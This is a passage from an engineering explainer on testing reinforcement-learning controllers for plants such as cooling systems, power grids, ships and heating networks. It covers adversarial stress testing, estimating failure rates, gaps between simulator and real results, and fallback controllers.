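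5. The search agent receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. Over many runs, it learns which disturbances earn the most.

In the usual version, the reward for a disturbance *x* in state *s* is

log P(x | s) during the run,
a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure,
−d if it ends without one,

where *d* is the distance from failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a sequence of likely disturbances earns more than a sequence of unlikely ones. Suppose the machines in the factory overheat if the pump trips during a heat wave, and also if it trips on the day a sensor freezes. With probabilities of 0.012 for the trip, 0.1 for the heat wave and 0.012 for the frozen sensor, the logarithms add up to −6.7 for the trip in a heat wave and −8.8 for the trip with the frozen sensor. The search will therefore favour the heat wave.

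The method does not need access to the controller's internals. Lee also describes a variant that looks for failures that occur in one system but not another. It could search for incidents that a PID controller handles but a learned policy does not.

### Two hostile ships

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (November 2026) used a search agent to test a simulated ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The agent steered two other ships by setting up to five intermediate waypoints for each. It was rewarded for steering towards an interception and penalised for abrupt changes of course. The researchers assumed that the likelihood of a manoeuvre followed a bell curve centred on no change, so the study does not show how probable collisions found this way would be in real traffic.

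The search agent caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. It averaged 66.8 over five separate trainings, and two other learning algorithms averaged 65.2 and 51.8. None of the three reliably found every failure. In one situation, only the algorithm with the lowest average found a collision. In two others, none of them did, apparently because the other ships were too slow or too badly placed to intercept. An unsuccessful search may therefore mean that the controller is safe, that the agent's task is impossible or that the search is poor.

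The researchers then changed the collision-avoidance system to turn left instead of right. The same search agent caused collisions in only 19 situations, which made the new system look much safer. But after they retrained the agent on both systems, it caused collisions in 55 situations with each. Most of the apparent improvement had occurred because the agent had not been trained against the new system. A fair comparison of two controllers therefore requires the same amount of search training against each. Here, one training run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

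The collision-avoidance system was a simple set of rules, not a learned policy, and the researchers already knew its main weakness: it could respond to only one ship at a time. The study therefore shows that the search can exploit a known weakness, but it is not evidence that the search discovers unknown ones. The search was also limited to its own list of possible events, which included course changes by other ships but not radar failure. Adversarial testing explores timing, severity and combinations more efficiently than random draws, but it can't add a missing event type.

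### Learned attackers on power grids

An older experiment, in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021), compared random and learned attacks on agents from the power-grid contests. An attacker cut one line about every four hours. It chose the line at random, with or without favouring heavily loaded lines, or used a policy trained to minimise the agent's reward. Unlike adaptive stress testing, that training ignored how likely each line was to fail.

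The table gives the average number of five-minute steps before a blackout, out of a maximum of 864 (three days). KAIST's agent won an earlier contest in 2020, and Baidu's won the later one, which included the opponent.

| Attacker | KAIST agent, small grid | KAIST agent, large grid | Baidu agent, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 | 864 |
| Random | 343 | 55 | 104 |
| Random, weighted by load | 322 | 44 | 155 |
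| Learned | 160 | 35 | 7 |

The learned attacker made the biggest difference for Baidu's agent, which lasted more than eight hours under random attacks and 35 minutes under learned ones. KAIST's agent on the large grid failed so quickly under random attacks that a cleverer attacker could not have made it fail much sooner. Weighting the attacks by load made them easier for Baidu's agent to withstand, although it seems a sensible way to make them harder.

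Pan and colleagues also found that KAIST's agent scored much higher than another contest entry when neither was attacked, but lower against two of three learned attackers. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the better agent was more brittle, because one of those two attackers had been trained against KAIST's agent itself, and against the second, KAIST's agent still lasted slightly longer than the other entry before a blackout.

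Training on random attacks did not protect KAIST's agent from the learned attacker: the agent lasted 24 steps with this training and 46 without it. Training against the learned attacker raised this to 333 steps, and also raised the agent's survival against random attacks from 65 steps to 308. However, the attacker stayed fixed while the agent adapted to it. The maritime study suggests that an attacker retrained against the improved agent might do considerably better.

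*Robust Gymnasium* lets a tester run the same task with either random or adversarial disturbances. In one demonstration, a language model received the task, the current state and the reward, and produced false readings for a policy that controlled a four-legged robot. The false readings reduced the policy's performance more than uniform random noise in the same range did. The benchmark's tasks mostly involve robots and games, so a tester would have to build the equivalent for an industrial plant.

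### From an example to a failure rate

Testers can use random draws to estimate how often a controller fails if the event distribution is right, whereas a search only provides examples of failure. The 68 collisions in 100 situations measure how often two ships under hostile control can cause a collision, not how often collisions happen at sea. Sitorus and colleagues treat finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as three separate goals.

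The tester can sometimes calculate the rate of a failure found by a search. Suppose the search shows that the machines overheat if the pump trips in a particular ten-minute window of the day. With a 1.2% chance of a trip per day, the expected rate is 0.012 × 10/1,440 per day, or about once in 33 years. This counts only one failure, so it is a lower limit on the total failure rate. For more complicated failures, the tester can use the search results to decide which events to make more frequent in importance sampling.

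The two methods therefore work well together. A search is useful during development, when an engineer can fix the weaknesses it finds. Once the policy is final, the engineer can use random draws to estimate how often it fails.

### Where event lists come from

Testers traditionally choose scenarios using expert knowledge, operating experience and risk analysis, according to Sitorus and colleagues. For a chemical or cooling plant, they usually start with a hazard and operability study. Engineers go through the plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen with no, less, more or reverse flow, then do the same for temperature and pressure. These questions suit event injection because they concern effects, so "less flow" covers the rag in the pipe even if nobody thought of it.

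Incident and maintenance records supply types of events that engineers did not think of, along with real frequencies and durations. Records of near misses, in which an operator or a backup prevented damage, are especially useful for testing a learned policy. If an operator has always restarted a certain pump by hand within a minute, its trips may never have caused damage worth recording, but they could once a policy is in charge. Operators can also check the list of events for omissions and name the plant states that worry them most. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) uses such states to guide adaptive stress testing.

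Records can also give an estimate of how much the list is missing. A formula that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet on record:

P(new type) ≈ number of types recorded exactly once / total number of recorded incidents

If a plant has recorded 200 incidents and 14 types occur only once among them, about 7% of future incidents will be of a new type. At one incident a week, that is three or four new types a year. The estimate holds only if the plant and its way of recording incidents stay the same, so it may be too low after a learned policy starts running the equipment differently. It also depends on how finely the engineers divide incidents into types, and it doesn't measure how harmful the new ones will be.

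A simple check is to draw up the list using only records from before a certain date, then count how many later incidents are on it. The tester can then simulate each incident missing from the list and see whether the policy handles it as well as the listed event with the most similar effect.

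## Do results from the simulator hold in the real plant?

Results from the simulator don't reliably hold in the real plant, even when nothing breaks. In a German research factory, a learned controller beat a rule-based one in simulation but did worse on the real heating network, in both cost and temperature. Simulations of incidents are probably even less accurate, because engineers fit simulators mostly to data from normal operation. Several checks can reduce the difference between simulated and real results, but reports on real deployments contain almost nothing about how learned policies behave when equipment fails.

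### Why incidents strain the simulator

Engineers might fit the cooling plant's model to a year of records in which the duty pump never stopped. Those records show how the water temperature responds when the flow varies between, say, 80% and 100% of its maximum, but not how it responds when the flow stops. The model's prediction for a pump trip therefore depends on details nobody has checked, such as how long the pump takes to run down and how fast the still water in the chiller cools.

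A model trained on normal operating records may not learn the effects of even ordinary commands. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes live tests at a university and a commercial building, where a learned controller used 9% and 13% less energy than the existing rules. Those rules had kept many commands the same throughout the historical records. A neural network trained on the records was accurate overall, but its predictions often didn't depend on the commands at all. The researchers discovered this by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the one cooling engineers expected. They eventually trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was in charge and trying varied commands, although they had about ten times as much data from the old rules.

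A model can also get averages right but extremes wrong. If the simulated water is 3 K too warm for half the day and 3 K too cold for the other half, its average temperature is correct, but its peaks are 3 K off, and the peaks determine whether the water exceeds a limit.

After a blackout affected over seven million people in western North America in August 1996, Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the sequence of events with the region's standard grid model. The simulation did not match the recordings, and it came close only after they extended the model and changed some of its data. Bhargava, Chen and Pal (2013), in *Using Phasor System Data in RTDMS & PGDA to Validate System Response*, describe a later simulation of an oscillation from January 2008. The simulated grid oscillated at 2.3 cycles per second, while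 the real one had oscillated at 3.8 to 4.3. They considered the overall match fairly good, and for many purposes it may be. But a controller that learned to damp the simulated oscillation could push at the wrong moments in the real one.

### The heating network in Darmstadt

The best direct comparison of simulated and real results comes from a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse how a learned controller performed on the factory's high-temperature heating network. The network has two gas-fuelled units that produce heat and electricity, a gas boiler, and a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat sources and the consumers. Every three minutes, the controller chose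 one of three settings for each of the four controllable units.

The team calibrated the simulator with measurements from the real network. Over a two-day check, its energy totals were within 6% of the measured values for electricity and 5% for gas. But several fitted constants were at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests errors in the model or the measurements.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real, rules | Real, learned |
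|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time of heat-and-power units per start (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The shortfall measures how far the water at the top of the buffer tank was below its target, which was 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise. Longer running times are better because frequent starts wear out the units.

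In simulation, the learned controller was 18% cheaper than the rules and slightly better at keeping the water hot. On the real network, it was 4% more expensive, and its temperature shortfall was three times that of the rules. The simulator also erred against the learned controller, predicting that it would start and stop the heat-and-power units far more often than the rules did. On the real network, the two were almost level.

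The simulated comparison covered 90 days, but the real one covered only three. In the real tests, the team gave both controllers the same heat demand and production schedule but could not start them with the tanks in the same state. Three days is too short a test to give much weight to a cost difference of 0.3 cents. The temperature result is more convincing, because the rule-based controller had the same shortfall in simulation and in the real plant, while the learned controller's shortfall almost quadrupled in the real plant. A cold tank at the start could explain part of that increase.

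One likely reason is that only the learned controller had been optimised in the simulator. Training reinforces whatever earns a reward there, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong. Rules that engineers wrote from experience are less prone to this problem.

The gap appeared in ordinary operation, with no injected incidents, even though engineers had built and calibrated the simulator for this network. Simulated results for a pump trip or a burst pipe deserve at least as much doubt.

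### Testing the policy alone or the whole system

The policy in Darmstadt never had sole control of the network. Local controllers still operated the pumps and valves, and a fallback controller using the old rules took over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left a permitted range. Most plants also have operators and automatic switches, called interlocks, that stop equipment when it becomes dangerous to run.

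A developer who wants to improve the policy needs to test it without these layers to see how well it handles an incident by itself. The plant's owner cares more about tests with all the layers included, because they show what would happen to the plant.

A fallback can hide a weak policy. Suppose policy A fails in 30% of pump trips, and the fallback rescues the plant in 90% of those failures. Policy B fails in only 5% of trips, but its failures are harder to fix, and the fallback rescues the plant in 40% of them. In a test of the whole system, both have a failure rate of 3%. But if a voltage dip trips the pump and disables the fallback at the same time, A fails 30% of the time and B fails 5% of the time.

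A weak policy can also trigger its fallback controller too often. In Darmstadt, the policy automatically regained control once the temperature was back in range. A policy that keeps driving the plant out of range would lose and regain control repeatedly, and each change might start or stop machinery. In the commercial cooling tests, an operator had to switch the learned controller back on by hand, which prevents this cycle but requires someone to be there. Testers should therefore report the number of takeovers, the time spent under fallback control, and the failures.

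A fallback does nothing while the system stays within the permitted range. During production in Darmstadt, the target was 70 °C at the top of the buffer tank, but the fallback activated only when the temperature in the middle of the tank fell below 45 °C. A shortfall of 3.5 K could last for weeks without triggering it.

The fallback can instead take over when the policy is in unfamiliar conditions, before it breaches a limit. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) proposes this for local power networks. A program estimates how much uncertainty a lack of data causes in the policy's predictions, and hands control to a conventional optimiser when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The researchers used data kept out of training to set the threshold, so that the fallback takes over in a chosen share of the critical states in that data. This share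 may not hold for types of incident missing from that data. The optimiser also relies on a model of the network that may be wrong after a failure.

A simulator that leaves out local controllers can also mislead. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran a learned policy for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The policy used the air temperature in the return duct and could adjust the heat pump only by changing the thermostat setting. The thermostat used its own, coarser sensor and often switched the heating off earlier than the policy predicted. A simulation in which the policy controls the heat pump directly would not have shown this problem.

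Operators are the hardest layer to simulate, partly because their skills change. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. An operator who rescues the plant in a test this year may not be able to do so after five years of watching a policy run it.

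### Comparing simulated incidents with recorded ones

A tester can confirm that an injected pump trip stopped the simulated flow, but needs a recording of a real trip to check whether the water then warms up as it would in the plant. The tester feeds the recorded weather, load and commands into the simulator, triggers the trip at the recorded time and compares the simulated temperatures with the recorded ones. The height and timing of the peak matter more than the average error.

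Grid engineers routinely check their models against the real system. After the 1996 blackout, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and used the results to check its grid model, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). WECC has also compared its models with a disturbance in May 2014 in which several generators tripped, both to check the models' accuracy and to explore what different control actions would have done. Testing a learned policy in a simulator also serves the second purpose.

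A good match with one recorded incident is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate, because engineers can often produce a match by adjusting any of several constants. Fitting the simulator to one incident and checking it on another is safer, but many plants have recorded only a few incidents of each type. The recordings also show the plant only under the old controller. If the learned policy responds differently to a trip, it may take the plant to states that no recording contains.

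### Varying the model along with the incidents

When engineers don't know a constant exactly, the tester can try several plausible values. For the cooling plant, the uncertain constants might include the pump's run-down time, the friction in the pipes and the heat stored in the machines. The tester draws one value for each constant, runs the policy through many random incidents, then repeats the test with new values.

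The results for each set should stay separate. Suppose a policy fails in 2% of pump trips in 17 of 20 versions of the model and in 40% of trips in the other three. The overall average is 7.7%, but no version has a failure rate near that. The real plant may resemble either group, so the next step is to measure whichever constant distinguishes them.

A study of a submarine reactor shows both the use and the limits of testing for model error. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, presented by Montana, Jacobs and colleagues at the 2026 European conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society, describes a policy for cooling a reactor after its coolant pumps fail. Without pumps, the water can still circulate because hot water rises and cold water sinks, but the flow depends on how far the submarine is tilted. The simplified simulator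 used eight heaters in place of the reactor, and the policy switched them on and off to produce as much heat as possible without exceeding a temperature limit. When the researchers also injected a fault in a heat exchanger, the policy switched off more heaters.

They falsified the temperature readings to represent errors in the simulator. During training, the readings were off by up to 1 K, in whichever direction made the policy's choice of action least certain. In testing, the policy kept the temperature below the limit with errors of up to 4 K, though only after an initial transient. With larger errors, the temperature exceeded the limit, but the policy's reward fell more slowly than that of a policy trained on true readings.

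This tests sensor errors more than model errors. A false reading does not change how fast the real water heats up or how strongly it circulates, which are the things a simulator is most likely to get wrong after a pump failure.

Montana and colleagues also approximated the policy with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that people can read. They found from the tree that the policy would turn on all the heaters if the two halves of the cooling loop had very different temperatures. They argue that this is probably harmless because the physics of the system prevents such differences. But this is the simulator's physics, and if the simulator is wrong about it, the real reactor could develop such a difference and the policy would heat it at full power.

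Varying the model's constants cannot reveal an error in its equations, because every version has the same equations. In Darmstadt, the constants that ended at the edge of their ranges may have been compensating for an effect that the model left out.

### Real hardware and small disturbances

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer and its network connections operate a simulated plant. This can reveal late commands, lost messages and rounding errors that a pure simulation leaves out. The plant's physics are still simulated, so errors in the physics model remain. CISA recommends starting with equipment built for testing, then using more realistic systems such as hardware in the loop, and only then testing in production.

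*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling, includes a further stage called shadow mode, in which the policy receives live data from the real plant and calculates commands that the plant does not carry out. If a real pump trips during this stage, engineers can see how the policy would have responded at first. After that, the live data, like an edited recording, do not show the effect that the policy's commands would have had on the plant.

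Engineers can also disturb the real plant slightly. On a cool night with the standby pump ready, they might stop the duty pump for two minutes and compare the temperatures with the simulator's prediction. This provides data that normal operation never does, but it can be inconvenient. Mulayim and colleagues note that learning an accurate model often requires pushing a system beyond its usual range. They chose not to do this in the house they studied and knowingly used an imperfect model. One of its fitted constants had the wrong sign, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. The controller still used about 21% less heating energy than a constant setting, so the error did little harm in ordinary winter weather.

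Testing a simulator against small disturbances in the real plant cannot show that it is accurate for large ones. If the water stops flowing for two minutes, the machines may barely warm, but after two hours the water in one of them might boil. A model fitted to the two-minute test would not predict this.

### Have learned policies faced real incidents?

None of the deployment reports described here covers how a learned policy controlled a real plant through an equipment failure such as a pump trip. Evidence from real plants is limited in general. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that deployment evidence for learned cooling control lags behind the sophistication of the algorithms.

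The house in Indiana provides the closest thing to a record of real incidents. Failures in measurement or in the connection to outside services interrupted the learned controller five times, for a total of about seven days. These faults were outside the policy and shut it down, so they did not test its response. They do suggest that testers should include lost connections among their incidents. A lost connection is especially harmful to a controller that keeps learning, because if a command never reaches the thermostat but the program records it as carried out, the controller learns something false about the command's effect.

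In the commercial cooling tests, some sensor readings went missing, got stuck or jumped suddenly. The program filled short gaps with earlier readings, so the policy briefly received the equivalent of a frozen sensor's output. Engineers noticed some other faults only when they monitored the controller closely or found that the plant had removed it from control. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* does not report how often these faults occurred or how much they reduced performance.

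Even a repair can be an incident for a learned policy. One chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor, and the policy learned to set that chiller to 47 °F so that its water would be at the 45 °F limit. If a technician had then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water 2 °F over the limit until the policy adapted.

A learned controller can become less accurate when a real plant leaves its usual state, even without a fault. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a fusion experiment in which a learned controller kept the plasma vertically stable in more than ten runs, usually to within a centimetre while the electric current through the plasma was steady. In one run, its accuracy dropped clearly during the planned ramp-down of the current.

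The longest record comes from a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials. The policy was trained on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. After that, it controlled the column directly. According to Yokogawa (2023), the company that supplied the system, it kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C and after modifications to the plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), an article sponsored by Yokogawa, adds that the policy handled daily changes in the feed and has run for more than four years without problems related to the model. The alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout, and operators could switch the policy off. Over four years, a chemical plant will almost certainly have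 had some failed sensors, stuck valves or tripped pumps, but neither account mentions any, so it is unclear whether the policy, an interlock or an operator dealt with them.
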